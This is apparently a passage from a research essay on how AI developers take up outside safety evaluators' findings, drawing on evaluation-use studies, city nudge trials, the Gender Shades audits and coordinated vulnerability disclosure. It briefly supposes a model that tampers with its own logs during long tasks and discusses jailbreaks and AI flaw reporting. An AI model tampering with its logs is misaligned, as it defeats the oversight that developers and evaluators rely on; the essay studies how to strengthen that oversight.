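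This division is useful because an evaluator controls only part of what determines uptake. For example, METR could make its recommendations on gpt-oss as clear as possible, but that couldn't change the time limit OpenAI had set for carrying them out.

In *Research on evaluation use*, Johnson, Greenseid and colleagues (2009) used the same framework to sort later studies. They found only 41 from 1986 to 2005 that met minimum quality standards, about two a year.

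A common hypothesis is that people are more likely to use an evaluation if they took part in it. Daigneault, in *Taking stock of four decades of quantitative research on stakeholder participation and evaluation use*, says an impressive number of studies are behind this hypothesis, but notes that only a minority are quantitative. Research on participation is also thinner than the amount of discussion suggests. Brandon and Fukunaga, in *Methods Used in Empirical Studies of Stakeholder Involvement in Program Evaluation*, narrowed 7,580 publications from 1985 to 2010 to 43 peer-reviewed articles that they examined closely.

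Even if participation increases use, an evaluator still has to decide whom to involve. Mark, Allen and Goodwin (2021) write in *Stakeholder Involvement in Evaluation* that there is little research to guide practice on any question about stakeholders except whether involving them increases use. The choice could matter a great deal at an AI company, because engineers can repair a filter but usually can't postpone a launch, and an executive who can postpone one may have no time for weekly meetings.

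### What partners do, and when they join

Partnered research takes Lomas's idea furthest, because the intended users help choose the questions, carry out the work or interpret the results. Canadian health researchers call it integrated knowledge translation. *Building an integrated knowledge translation (IKT) evidence base* describes the ideal as involving users from the first research question to the publication and application of the findings.

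Gagliardi, Berta and colleagues (2016), in *Integrated knowledge translation (IKT) in health care*, looked for evidence that partnerships between researchers and health managers or policymakers are effective. From 14,754 articles, they found 13 studies that both described and evaluated such a partnership. Meetings were the most common activity. Decision-makers helped to plan the research in 10 of the studies and to spread or apply the results in 7. The studies rarely made clear who attended which meetings or what they decided there.

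Studies of the partnerships reported many benefits, but few reported uptake. Seven found that the partners had become better at working together or at doing and using research, and four found that decision-makers had come to value research more. Only four assessed whether anyone had used the research in a decision. Of these, two reported an influence on policy, one reported an influence on services, and one reported that policymakers had not used the research. An AI developer and an evaluator could likewise have a good working relationship without the developer fixing any of the problems the evaluator found.

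Gagliardi and colleagues could not link better outcomes to any feature of the partnerships. In the four studies that reported only good results, the partnerships used between one and eight different activities. One of these studies involved decision-makers throughout the research, and the other three involved them at some stages. Of the seven partnerships with dedicated government funding, two had only good results, four had mixed results, and one had poor results or none.

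The evidence for early engagement is especially thin, as only one of the 13 studies named an early start as something that had helped. Anyone who recommends early contact to AI evaluators is therefore relying mostly on common sense and on what people say in interviews. But Gagliardi and colleagues could easily have missed a large effect, because they had so few studies and such patchy descriptions of what the partners did.

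*A review of reviews on principles, strategies, outcomes and impacts of research partnerships approaches* (Hoekstra, Mrklas and colleagues, 2020) covered a much wider range of research, drawing on 86 earlier reviews. Many of the partners were patients, service users or local community members with no power to change policy. Eighteen of the reviews, covering roughly 870 studies, had enough detail to show when partners took part.

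| Stage of the research | Studies in which partners took part |
|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | 423 of 787 (54%) |
| Designing the study | 393 of 831 (47%) |
| Collecting data | 374 of 824 (45%) |
| Analysing or interpreting the data | 299 of 709 (42%) |
| Spreading the findings | 214 of 723 (30%) |

The percentages are approximate because some studies may appear in more than one review. They suggest that partners often help at the beginning and then play a smaller part. This fits poorly with the theory that partnership increases uptake, since one would expect users to be most valuable when somebody has to decide what to do with the results. But the reviews may have missed some of the partners' work, and 15 of the 18 reported that studies didn't properly describe how or when partners took part.

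Hoekstra and colleagues sorted the reported outcomes into 20 groups. The most common group, personal benefits that partners felt, such as more confidence or a sense of being valued, made up 15% of all the outcomes the reviews mentioned. Changes to policies, services or health made up about 10%. The reviews also reported harms, including conflict, biased data and tokenism (involving people only for appearances). Hoekstra and colleagues say that few studies evaluate partnerships, and that these mainly record what participants perceived.

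More recent work has improved the questionnaires used to assess partnerships more than the evidence about their effects. Mrklas, Merali and colleagues (2022), in *How are health research partnerships assessed?*, searched up to June 2021 for studies that had assessed partnerships with properly tested tools, and found 37. Only 14 of them reported any outcomes or impacts, and 43 of the 48 outcomes were positive.

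The 90% success rate probably reflects who answers the questions and which results researchers choose to publish, rather than whether partnerships achieve their aims. People who have spent years on a project have reason to think well of it. Most of the 37 studies also surveyed participants only once, so they can't show how things changed or what would have happened if the researchers had done the study themselves and sent a clear summary.

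### What partnership costs

Evaluators who spend time on a partnership have less time for tests. In *The dark side of coproduction*, Oliver, Kothari and Mays (2019) argue that advocates of partnered research, or coproduction, talk almost exclusively about its benefits. Partnerships need extra meetings, travel and administration, and people who can keep the loudest participant from taking over. They can also cause quarrels and burnout. In the experience of Oliver, Kothari and Mays, this work often falls on junior and temporary staff, and journals may not want the results.

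The most important drawback of partnership for a safety evaluator is lost independence, which can happen at each stage of a study. A partner who helps choose the questions can steer researchers away from uncomfortable ones, or towards a study that justifies a decision the partner has already made. The partner can also press for a kinder description of the results, or try to hold back unwelcome findings from publication. Each request may look reasonable on its own, and a researcher who wants the relationship to last has a reason to agree.

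If a partner changes some findings, outsiders may doubt the honest ones too, because they can't easily tell which ones were changed. For instance, after OpenAI asked METR to remove a passage from its gpt-oss review, a sceptical reader had only METR's word that the conclusions were unaffected.

Officials who work closely with researchers also take a risk, because they may have to admit to political uncertainty or past mistakes. A developer takes a similar risk when it gives an evaluator a list of its known weaknesses, and in return it will probably want some control over what the evaluator publishes. Confidentiality can therefore make partners more candid with each other but their work less useful to the public.

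Oliver, Kothari and Mays draw partly on their own experience and don't measure how often the problems they describe occur. They acknowledge there is little evidence for or against coproduction, and recommend that researchers first decide what a partnership is for and then ask whether a simpler approach would work.

*Lost in the shadows*, a reply in the same journal, objects that critics of coproduction define it too broadly and treat bad practice as an inherent flaw. It also argues that they apply legitimate concerns about research with practitioners to work with patients and marginalised people. That may be a fair defence of partnerships with patients, but concerns about a partner's influence apply in full when an evaluator works with a large AI company, because the company is the more powerful of the two.

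### What carries over to AI developers

The partnership reviews leave out the arrangements closest to AI evaluation. Gagliardi and colleagues excluded collaborations between physicians and industry, and Hoekstra and colleagues excluded papers focused on partnerships between universities and companies. Mrklas and colleagues allowed industry partners, but many of the studies they found were about community health coalitions. None of these reviews can therefore show how a company behaves when its partner's findings threaten one of its products.

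An AI developer has a commercial stake in the result of a safety test, because it may lose sales to a competitor if its model fails. It often controls the terms of the test as well. A health ministry that commissions a study of a new screening test may have no comparable stake, since either result could help it spend its money well.

Governments, like companies, have a stake in what evaluations find. The Federation of American Scientists' essay says that many policy leaders don't want to know that their idea has failed, and that publishing evidence of waste is politically damaging. Innvær and colleagues listed power and budget struggles among the main barriers to using research. A ministry that evaluates its own flagship programme is therefore a better comparison for an AI company than a ministry that wants advice about a disease. If contact with researchers often fails to overcome an official's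 attachment to a programme, it is unlikely to overcome a company's attachment to a product worth billions.

The practical advice carries over better because it doesn't depend on the developer's motives. Knowing the release date and the open decisions helps an evaluator plan. Gagliardi and colleagues point out that decision-makers are included in these partnerships because they have the authority to change policy or practice. An AI evaluator should likewise look for contacts with the authority to make changes, such as rebuilding a filter, rather than friendly contacts in the communications department.

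Contact also doesn't give a finding a formal place in a decision. The Federation of American Scientists' essay describes a framework with three kinds of institution. Some produce knowledge that others are free to ignore, some belong to a process in which decision-makers must consider their findings, and some work under rules that trigger a change when evidence reaches a certain strength. The 2018 US law aimed for the second arrangement, but agencies often ended up with findings they could ignore. AI developers also seem free to ignore most outside evaluations. A developer could change this in its safety framework, without a new partnership.

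How closely an evaluator should work with a developer probably depends on the question. Oliver, Kothari and Mays tentatively suggest less coproduction when people are likely to contest the findings, or when the partner is directly responsible for the success of the thing under study. They suggest more when the research can't go ahead without the partner's cooperation, or when its main purpose is to improve how something works rather than to decide whether to proceed. AI evaluation meets conditions on both sides, because the developer is responsible for the model and controls access to it.

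Evaluators could separate helping a developer improve its safeguards from judging its models. If UK AISI wants to help OpenAI strengthen a biological filter, both benefit from weekly meetings, shared lists of weaknesses and repeated attacks on new versions. When an evaluator is judging whether a model is safe enough to release, it still needs access and technical help, but it should set its own criteria and write its own conclusions. The developer could check the report for factual errors and dangerous details without having a say in the verdict.

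## What experiments and comparisons found about getting research used

Five studies compare groups of organisations or check what organisations did after they received a result, which makes them better evidence than officials' opinions. They measure use in different ways, from understanding a report to changing a letter that a city sends every year, and their findings depend heavily on the measure.

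### Understanding a report without acting on it

*"Interaction" and research utilisation in health policies and programs* (Kothari, Birch and Charles, 2005) compared six public health units in Ontario, Canada. All six received the same research report on preventing breast cancer, but only three had helped to produce it. The researchers used group interviews and the units' documents to follow three stages of use: reading the report, making sense of it, and applying it to policies and programmes.

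The units that had helped with the report understood its analysis better and valued it more than the units that hadn't, but they didn't apply it more. Both groups used the report to confirm that their existing programmes agreed with the research and to compare their performance with that of other units. Whether the partnership counts as a success therefore depends on whether understanding or application is measured.

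Kothari and colleagues had three units in each group, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect on whether units applied the findings. They also didn't assign units to groups at random, so the units that helped may already have been more interested in research. There may also have been little to apply, since a unit whose programme already matches the findings has no reason to change it.

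### Emails and knowledge brokers in Canada

A larger study did use random assignment. Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues (2009), in *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation*, invited all 141 public health departments in Canada to take part, and 108 agreed. The subject was how to promote healthy body weight in children. The researchers divided the departments into three groups of 36:

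- The first had access to an online registry of systematic reviews, which pool the results of earlier studies.
- The second had the registry and also received seven weekly emails, each linking to a relevant review and a short summary of it.
- The third had the registry, the emails and a knowledge broker, a specialist who got in touch at least once a month, offered a visit and training, and helped staff apply the evidence to their own plans.

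The main measure was a manager's rating, from 1 to 7, of how far research had been considered in a recent decision. Ratings rose in all three groups, with no reliable difference between them. The broker group should have improved most if closer contact leads to more use, but its rating rose by 0.09 points less than the registry group's (95% confidence interval: 0.78 less to 0.60 more). The email group's rating rose by 0.42 points less than the registry group's (1.10 less to 0.26 more).

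The second measure was the number of policies and practices each department said it was using, out of 11 backed by good evidence. The averages below are calculated from the estimates Dobbins and colleagues report.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Registry only | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Registry and emails | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Registry, emails and broker | 6.5 | 6.1 |

The email group gained 1.67 more programmes than the registry group (95% confidence interval, 0.37 to 2.97), while the broker group did no better than the registry group. This is only tentative evidence that short, relevant messages work better than a personal relationship. The email group started about one programme behind, so part of its rise may be a return to normal after a low first count. The broker group received the same emails, so if the emails worked, something about the broker must have cancelled their effect. Dobbins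 and colleagues suggest that the broker's many activities may have diluted the message, or that training staff to appraise evidence slowed their decisions.

The one full-time broker also had to serve 30 departments, which left less than two weeks a year for each. About 30% of the departments in the group took little or no part. Twenty of the 108 departments didn't complete the final survey, and in 30% of departments a different person answered it.

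The effect also depended on how much a department already valued research. In departments that valued research less, the broker group improved most. In those that valued it highly, the email group improved and the broker group seemed to get worse. Teams that already want evidence may mainly need someone to send them the right page, and other teams may need help before any report is useful to them. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on splitting an already modest sample.

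Other trials give little reason to expect large effects. *The effectiveness of knowledge translation strategies used in public health*, a systematic review, included five randomised trials that measured changes in practice. Only the one by Dobbins and colleagues found a significant difference between groups.

### Matching researchers with congressional offices

The most favourable evidence for contact between researchers and policymakers comes from the US Congress, where a team at Pennsylvania State University developed the Research-to-Policy Collaboration. *Federal use of research evidence*, by Green, Crowley and Scott, describes its three steps. Staff first find out what evidence legislative offices need, then prepare a network of researchers to respond quickly, and finally help the two sides keep working together. The process starts with the office's question, unlike a normal briefing.

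In a pilot, the team matched researchers with ten congressional offices, which made 79 requests for help such as briefs, speakers and policy analysis. Crowley and colleagues published the results of a larger randomised trial in 2021. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, written by the team behind the model, reports that the trial showed an effect on the use of research evidence in legislation. It also claims that no earlier solution had been experimentally proven effective. That claim is too strong given the Canadian emails, although they worked on only one of two measures.

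The trial is encouraging for structured contact, but its measure limits what it can show about decisions. *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers' use of research evidence* (Long, Green and colleagues) describes the survey of staff and the method of coding the text of bills that the team developed to study Congress. A legislator may put research into a bill because it changed her mind, or because it supports what she already wanted, which would be symbolic use. Many bills also never become law. The team's later trial with state legislators, *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023), measured research use in public discourse, which is even further removed from decisions.

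### A 45-minute session for Brazilian mayors

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues measured beliefs in one experiment and policies in another. In the first, 764 officials from 579 Brazilian municipalities estimated the effect of an early childhood programme and could then learn what a real study of such a programme had found. On average they moved their estimates towards the study's result, although about a quarter didn't change them.

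The officials gave only somewhat more weight to larger studies. They gave a large Colombian study 1.8 times as much weight, relative to their earlier beliefs, as a smaller Jamaican one. Under simple statistical assumptions, the difference in sample size would have justified a ratio of 10.9.

The second experiment covered 1,818 municipalities and took place at a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. The researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, which had increased tax payments in several earlier trials. A presenter explained the evidence, and mayors left with a printed summary. Fifteen to 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality sent such reminders, and reached someone in 81% of municipalities.

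In the control group, 32% of municipalities sent reminders. Attending the session raised the probability of sending them by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the average gain across everyone invited was about 4 points. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) fitted a simple model to the same data, with a stricter definition of the policy, and estimated an effect about twice its standard error, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

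A single session changed some policies even though the mayors had no part in the research. Hjort and colleagues note that the session may have worked by making mayors aware of the letters or reminding them that unpaid taxes were a problem, and that a recommendation without the evidence might have worked as well. The researchers also chose the policy because it was cheap, easy and not obviously political.

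### What 30 US cities did with their own trials

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed cities that had strong reason to use the results because they had helped produce them. The North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team works with city governments to test "nudges", small changes in how a message is worded or presented, meant to influence what people do. One trial compared a city's standard letter about an unpaid traffic fine with a simpler version and counted how many recipients of each paid.

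From 2015 to 2019, the team and 30 cities ran 73 such randomised trials. City staff helped design each message, and lawyers and communications teams resolved their objections before the trial. The team tried to test only changes the city could plausibly adopt, and afterwards gave the city a short plain-language report and a presentation. On average, the nudges raised the outcome by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%.

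The records didn't show what cities did after the trials, so from March 2021 the researchers spent a year contacting every city department involved, and eventually got an answer for all 73 trials. They counted a trial as leading to adoption if the city used any of the tested nudges in its communications afterward, even if it later stopped. This is a much better sample than the public cases in AI evaluation because it includes trials that didn't lead to adoption.

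The cities adopted 20 of the 73 changes, or 27%. They were only slightly more likely to adopt changes that had produced a statistically significant improvement (one that chance alone would rarely produce), at 30% compared with 25% for the rest. Adoption rose from 17% for the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% for the third with the largest, but this difference could be due to chance.

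Cities were far more likely to adopt a nudge that revised a communication they already sent than one that required a new communication. In 21 trials, the nudge revised an existing communication, such as a yearly letter. In the other 52, the city had sent nothing similar before the trial. The next table divides the trials by type of communication and result, using counts calculated from the percentages that DellaVigna and colleagues report.

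| | Significant improvement | No significant improvement | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing communication | 9 of 10 (90%) | 5 of 11 (45%) | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| New communication | 1 of 23 (4%) | 5 of 29 (17%) | 6 of 52 (12%) |
| All trials | 10 of 33 (30%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 20 of 73 (27%) |

Cities seem to have hardly cared whether a nudge worked (bottom row), except when they already had a letter to put it in (top row). When a nudge needed a new communication, cities almost never kept it even if it had clearly worked, and they dropped some that had raised the outcome by more than 20 percentage points. The difference between 90% and 45% is uncertain because the cells are small, and it was weaker when DellaVigna and colleagues looked at the size of the effect instead of its significance. The difference between 67% and 12% is much more certain.

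The overall rate of 27% therefore reflects the mix of trials as much as it reflects the cities. If all 73 trials had revised existing communications and the 67% rate had held, cities would have adopted about 49 changes, compared with about 8 if all the trials had used new communications. An average uptake rate for AI evaluations would likewise depend partly on how many findings called for something the developer had never done.

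### Why an existing letter mattered more than a good result

Trials with existing communications might have differed in some other way that explains the gap. DellaVigna and colleagues examined several possibilities:

- **Cost.** A city has to pay for a new mailing every year, but the gap was almost the same for emails and texts, which cost next to nothing to send.
- **Better-run cities.** Cities with more staff and money might both send more letters and adopt more changes. Comparing trials within the same city left the gap at 59 percentage points.
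- **Other features of the trials.** The gap was 60 points, with a standard error of 15, after adjusting for the size of the effect, the policy area, the seniority of the city's staff and several other factors.

They conclude that the main cause is organisational inertia. To keep using a nudge, a city has to decide whether to send a message and then what to write in it. With an existing letter, someone already has the job of sending it, so the city only has to change the wording, which is easy. A new letter often exists only because of the trial, and when the trial ends, nobody has the job of sending the next one.

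The records fit this explanation. Whenever a city did not adopt a nudge tested in a new communication, it had stopped sending the communication altogether rather than changing the wording. In five of the six cases where a city tested several nudges and adopted one, it chose the most effective.

Lack of understanding doesn't seem to explain the low rate either. Years later, 14 of the 15 staff who said they remembered their trial's result remembered it correctly. Cities were more likely to adopt a change if someone who had worked on the trial was still in the department (33%, compared with 19%), though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

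The trials that used an existing letter were not chosen at random, so an unmeasured difference, such as how much the city wanted the change, could still account for some of the gap. But setting up a new message takes more work than editing an old one, so a city willing to do it was presumably more enthusiastic, which should have raised adoption of new messages.

Attributing non-adoption to "inertia" also leaves open what would overcome it. DellaVigna and colleagues asked city staff what would help them adopt a successful nudge, covering 25 trials in which the city hadn't adopted a promising one, and asked 45 other officials the same question. Both groups rated priority from decision-makers highest, and stronger evidence and simple reminders lowest. One official described evaluation as an "extra" on top of people's regular jobs that gets dropped unless a manager expects it. These are only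 opinions, but they are consistent with what the cities did.

Before publishing the results, the researchers asked 118 people, mostly academics and staff of nudge units, to predict them. The average forecast of overall adoption was 32%, close to the actual rate. But the forecasters expected an existing communication to add 11 percentage points, and it added 55. They also overestimated how much the strength of the evidence mattered. Their ranking of the obstacles was, if anything, the reverse of the true one. This is a good reason to be careful with interviews about why AI findings go unused, because people who know a field well can recognise every obstacle and still misjudge which one matters most.

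In 22% of cases, cities used a trial more loosely, by applying its ideas to a different message or running more trials of their own. This was more common after a significant result, but whether a communication already existed made no difference. A strong result may therefore have affected what staff thought and tried elsewhere even when the tested message lapsed. DellaVigna and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because it relies on what staff chose to mention.

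### Partnership, early contact and existing routines

The five studies suggest that partnership matters less than its advocates claim. In Ontario, it improved understanding of research but not its application. The Canadian broker had no measurable effect beyond that of a series of emails, and the Brazilian mayors acted on research they had not been involved in. Only the congressional trial favours close contact, and its outcome measure was the content of legislation.

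The US cities did not adopt nearly three quarters of the tested changes, even though every trial had partnership and early contact. Because every trial had both, the trials can't show what either one adds. Adoption might have been lower without them, because early work with lawyers and communications staff removed objections that could have blocked a change later. Early engagement is a sensible idea, but none of the five studies tested it by varying only the timing of contact.

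There is better evidence that research gets used when it fits existing routines, though most of it comes from one study. DellaVigna and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the Brazilian data and estimate that the session persuaded about 42% of attending municipalities that already sent letters to adopt the recommended wording. It moved only about 3% of the others towards either the letter or the wording. The 42% estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 21 percentage points, and another model fits the data about as well. They also cite a study of innovations funded by the US aid agency, which found that innovations using existing distribution networks were three times as likely to reach a large scale. Lower costs may explain some of that difference.

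A conversation can help someone understand a finding and want to use it. But whether the organisation still acts on the finding a year later seems to depend more on whether doing so is part of somebody's job.

### From a city's letters to an AI developer's models

Some findings about AI models closely resemble a change to an existing letter. If an evaluator discovers a jailbreak and the developer regularly retrains its filter, the team can add the new examples to the next round. Other findings resemble a new mailing. If the evaluator finds that a model sometimes tampers with its own logs during long tasks, and the remedy is a monitor that nobody has built, someone has to design the monitor, pay for it, and read its alerts every day after the evaluator has left.

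METR's recommendations on gpt-oss allow a rough comparison with the cities. OpenAI adopted 5 of the 7 recommendations on how to draw out the model's abilities, which mostly changed experiments it was already planning, but only 2 of the 6 that asked for additional tests. The results from the cities would lead us to expect this difference, but urgency could explain it just as well, because METR had marked 4 of the 7 as highly urgent and only 1 of the 6. Unlike the cities, OpenAI did seem to consider how much a recommendation mattered, since it adopted nearly all of the urgent ones.

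The results from the cities also suggest checking later whether a change lasted. In trials with new communications, every city sent the message during the trial, but most then stopped. An AI developer could likewise run an evaluator's recommended test on one model and skip it on the next. DellaVigna and colleagues checked two to six years after the trials, whereas published accounts of AI evaluations mostly cover the response to a single model or report. A developer's adoption rate could therefore be much higher when measured at release than when measured two models later.

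The comparison is weakest when a finding calls for delay. A city that ignored a good result went back to sending nothing. At a developer, the existing routine leads to a release, and staff would have to interrupt it to follow a recommendation to wait. Inertia would therefore work against the recommendation even if they all agreed with it.

Delay is also expensive, while the nudges were cheap. Many helped cities to collect money or get people to register, which the cities already wanted, and the trials began only after political and legal objections were dealt with. DellaVigna and colleagues warn that political barriers and costs may be larger and harder to remove in other settings. Their results therefore can't show that better routines would get a developer to accept an expensive recommendation. If anything, 27% is a high benchmark for the adoption of such recommendations, because it comes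 from cheap changes that the cities had helped to choose.

There are also reasons to expect more uptake from AI developers than from city governments. A risk of serious harm is more likely to get senior attention than the wording of a parking letter, and city staff said they lacked attention from decision-makers. Companies might also act on evidence more quickly than city governments, as the forecasters expected. But the examples DellaVigna and colleagues list are discouraging. Only 14% of 132 football manufacturers in Pakistan took up a more efficient production method after researchers showed them evidence for it, and none of ten sites of an American car rental company adopted a tested change in pricing. Since these companies passed up changes that could have saved or earned them money, a commercial motive doesn't guarantee that developers will act on safety findings that are expensive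 to address.

DellaVigna and colleagues note that some companies test versions of a web page on software that automatically switches to the winner. This would remove inertia altogether, because nobody has to decide to adopt the result. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent is a test that a model must pass before release, with the threshold set in advance. A failed test would then hold the model back by default, and someone would have to argue for releasing it. The developer would still lose as much from a delay, however, and executives under enough pressure could override the rule or loosen the threshold.

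Before testing, an evaluator could ask who would build and then run any new remedy the findings might require. If nobody can answer, a good report alone probably won't be enough, and the evaluator still has time to raise the matter with someone senior.

Evaluators could also get more of their findings used by concentrating on those that fit what developers already do, but this could be a mistake. In the US cities, adopting every nudge with a positive effect would have improved outcomes by an average of 2.70 percentage points, but the nudges the cities adopted improved them by only 0.89. About 85% of the lost benefit came from trials with new communications. Similarly, an evaluator that reported only jailbreaks that a developer could fix in its next filter update might see most of its findings used, while the developer never built a monitor it lacked.

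## What public audits, disclosure deadlines and legal duties add

Closer cooperation probably won't persuade a developer that understands a finding but doesn't want to pay for the remedy. Outsiders can try to make it embarrassing, risky or illegal to ignore the finding. They can publish results that name the company, set a date for publication, keep a public tally of recommendations, or ask legislators to require a response. There is some evidence that publicity works, but it comes from older and simpler products than frontier AI models. Legal duties to respond are still mostly proposals.

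### Naming companies in a public audit

The best-known study of the effects of publicity looked at software that classifies people as male or female from a photograph. In May 2017 the Gender Shades audit, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The auditors used photographs of parliamentarians, chosen to include similar numbers of men and women and of lighter- and darker-skinned people. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on the group they classified best.

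The auditors gave all three companies advance notice by sending them the paper, with company names removed, on 19 December 2017. The New York Times reported the results 52 days later, on 9 February 2018, and the published version of the paper named the companies.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 to see whether the companies had improved. It also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered. The "gap" in the table is the percentage-point difference in error rate between the groups that each product classified worst and best.

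| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5 | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4 | 8.7% |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions within about six months of the private warning, and IBM did so in 66 days. The three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. In 2018, the error rates of Amazon and Kairos, which the audit did not name, were closer to the named companies' rates before the audit than after it.

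This is verified uptake, since the researchers measured the change themselves. That matters because IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its replica of the test, while the auditors measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. Both figures may be correct, but a reader who had only IBM's would have thought the problem nearly solved.

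The comparison between named and unnamed companies is much weaker evidence. Nobody measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point. The researchers also didn't choose the companies at random. They picked Amazon because it was promoting its software to police forces, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit. With only five companies, one unusual product could change the result. The named companies might also have already had better versions in development, though it's unlikely that all three did.

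Even if the audit caused the improvements, it isn't clear which part of it did. The companies received a private warning, bad press and a ranking against their competitors, all within a few months. IBM's new version was ready two weeks after the press coverage, so its engineers had probably started work between the private warning and the coverage, perhaps because they knew that publication was coming.

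Later tests suggest that companies fix what auditors measure. *Saving Face* (2020) tested companies on several face-analysis tasks and found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in gender classification. Both had already faced public audits on that task and released updates. A 2019 NIST study covered 189 algorithms, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. On that task, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A company could have done very well on a repeat of Gender Shades while selling a matching product with this problem.

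The larger commercial decisions came later, in June 2020, during widespread protests over racial equity in the United States. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to the police until Congress passed a law on it. Campaigners and legislators had cited Gender Shades by then, so the audit may have contributed, but one audit of gender classification is not enough to explain these decisions.

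Safety evaluators can't copy all of this. Gender Shades needed only the access any paying customer had, although auditors of this kind may breach a company's terms of service and can't always count on legal protection. An evaluator that tests an unreleased model under a non-disclosure agreement usually needs the developer's permission to publish. A working jailbreak also helps people do harm, unlike error rates for photographs. But evaluators could run the same test on several developers' released models, publish the scores side by side without the dangerous details, and repeat the test six months later. To discourage narrow fixes, they could change some of the tasks between rounds.

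### How a disclosure deadline works

Gender Shades borrowed its private warning from software security, where researchers who find a flaw commonly give the vendor a fixed period to repair it. The procedure, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, usually runs as follows:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and records how to reproduce it.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, along with a date for publication.
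3. The vendor reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
4. The vendor writes, tests and releases a patch.
5. The researcher and the vendor publish the details, so that customers know why they should install the patch.
6. If the date passes without a patch, the researcher or coordinator can publish anyway, perhaps after a short extension.

CERT normally publishes a vulnerability 45 days after it receives the report, even if the vendor has done nothing, which gives the vendor a reason to act quickly. Under most agreements with AI developers, an evaluator's findings stay unpublished if the developer does nothing.

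Publishing a flaw also lets attackers read the details. Whether deadlines make customers safer therefore depends partly on how much faster vendors patch a flaw that is public or about to become so. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated this from records of real vulnerabilities in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They found that, at any given moment, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch for a flaw once it was public. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws.

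The estimate depends on correcting for a serious selection problem. The Shape of Code blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data the same researchers had released for 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. The blogger suggests that people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fixed those first. If so, a simple comparison would hide any benefit of public disclosure.

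After adjusting for severity and several other factors, the blogger concludes that patches took about 35% longer when reports stayed private. The printed results don't seem to support this. The statistical model estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so a positive coefficient for private reports means those patches came sooner. For a flaw of average severity, the coefficients imply that private reports led to faster patches in 2001 and 2002, and slower patches only in 2003. The blogger also calls the averaging "hand waving" and the model's quality very poor.

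The blog post therefore does not confirm the finding by Arora and colleagues, and it shows how much the answer can depend on the model and the year. Their peer-reviewed estimate deserves more weight, but it is over 15 years old and concerns vendors that could usually repair a flaw by changing code.

### Why an AI flaw is harder to report and close

AI researchers have no procedure for reporting flaws as settled as the one in network security. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reports that Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said at its 2024 workshop that people who test networks for security holes follow rules about whom to tell and when, but that with AI flaws he just wrote a paper and posted it online. It wasn't clear whom to tell first. A flaw in a model that other companies have built into their products affects all of them, and the researcher may not know who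 they are.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations, and only three accepted anonymous reports. The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest 53. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and from where. Most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box, so an engineer may have to ask the reporter for details before starting work.

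A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, but companies that receive a report don't normally pass it on. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to address this. Someone reporting a flaw fills in one form, with six required fields, and can send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. The team consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

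FLARE-AI should help reports reach the right people, but it puts little pressure on them to act because it has no public disclosure process of its own. A researcher would still have to set a disclosure deadline separately.

At the Princeton workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a more complete proposal, called coordinated flaw disclosure. It adapts the software procedure to AI and has four parts:

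- longer model cards (documents that describe a model)
- automated checks of reported flaws
- a process for settling disputes
- a scope that changes as people find new uses for models

The process for settling disputes may be the most important part. Software vendors rarely dispute that exposing customers' passwords is a flaw, but an AI developer and a researcher may disagree about whether a model has a flaw. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A developer can therefore answer that its policy permits the behaviour, and a disclosure deadline won't resolve that disagreement.

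AI flaws are also harder to reproduce than many software bugs, which appear every time someone follows the same steps. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a jailbreak succeeds in 5% of attempts, a developer's engineers who try it 20 times have a 36% chance of seeing no success (0.95 to the power of 20). They might then close the report in good faith, although an attacker who tries it a thousand times would succeed about 50 times.

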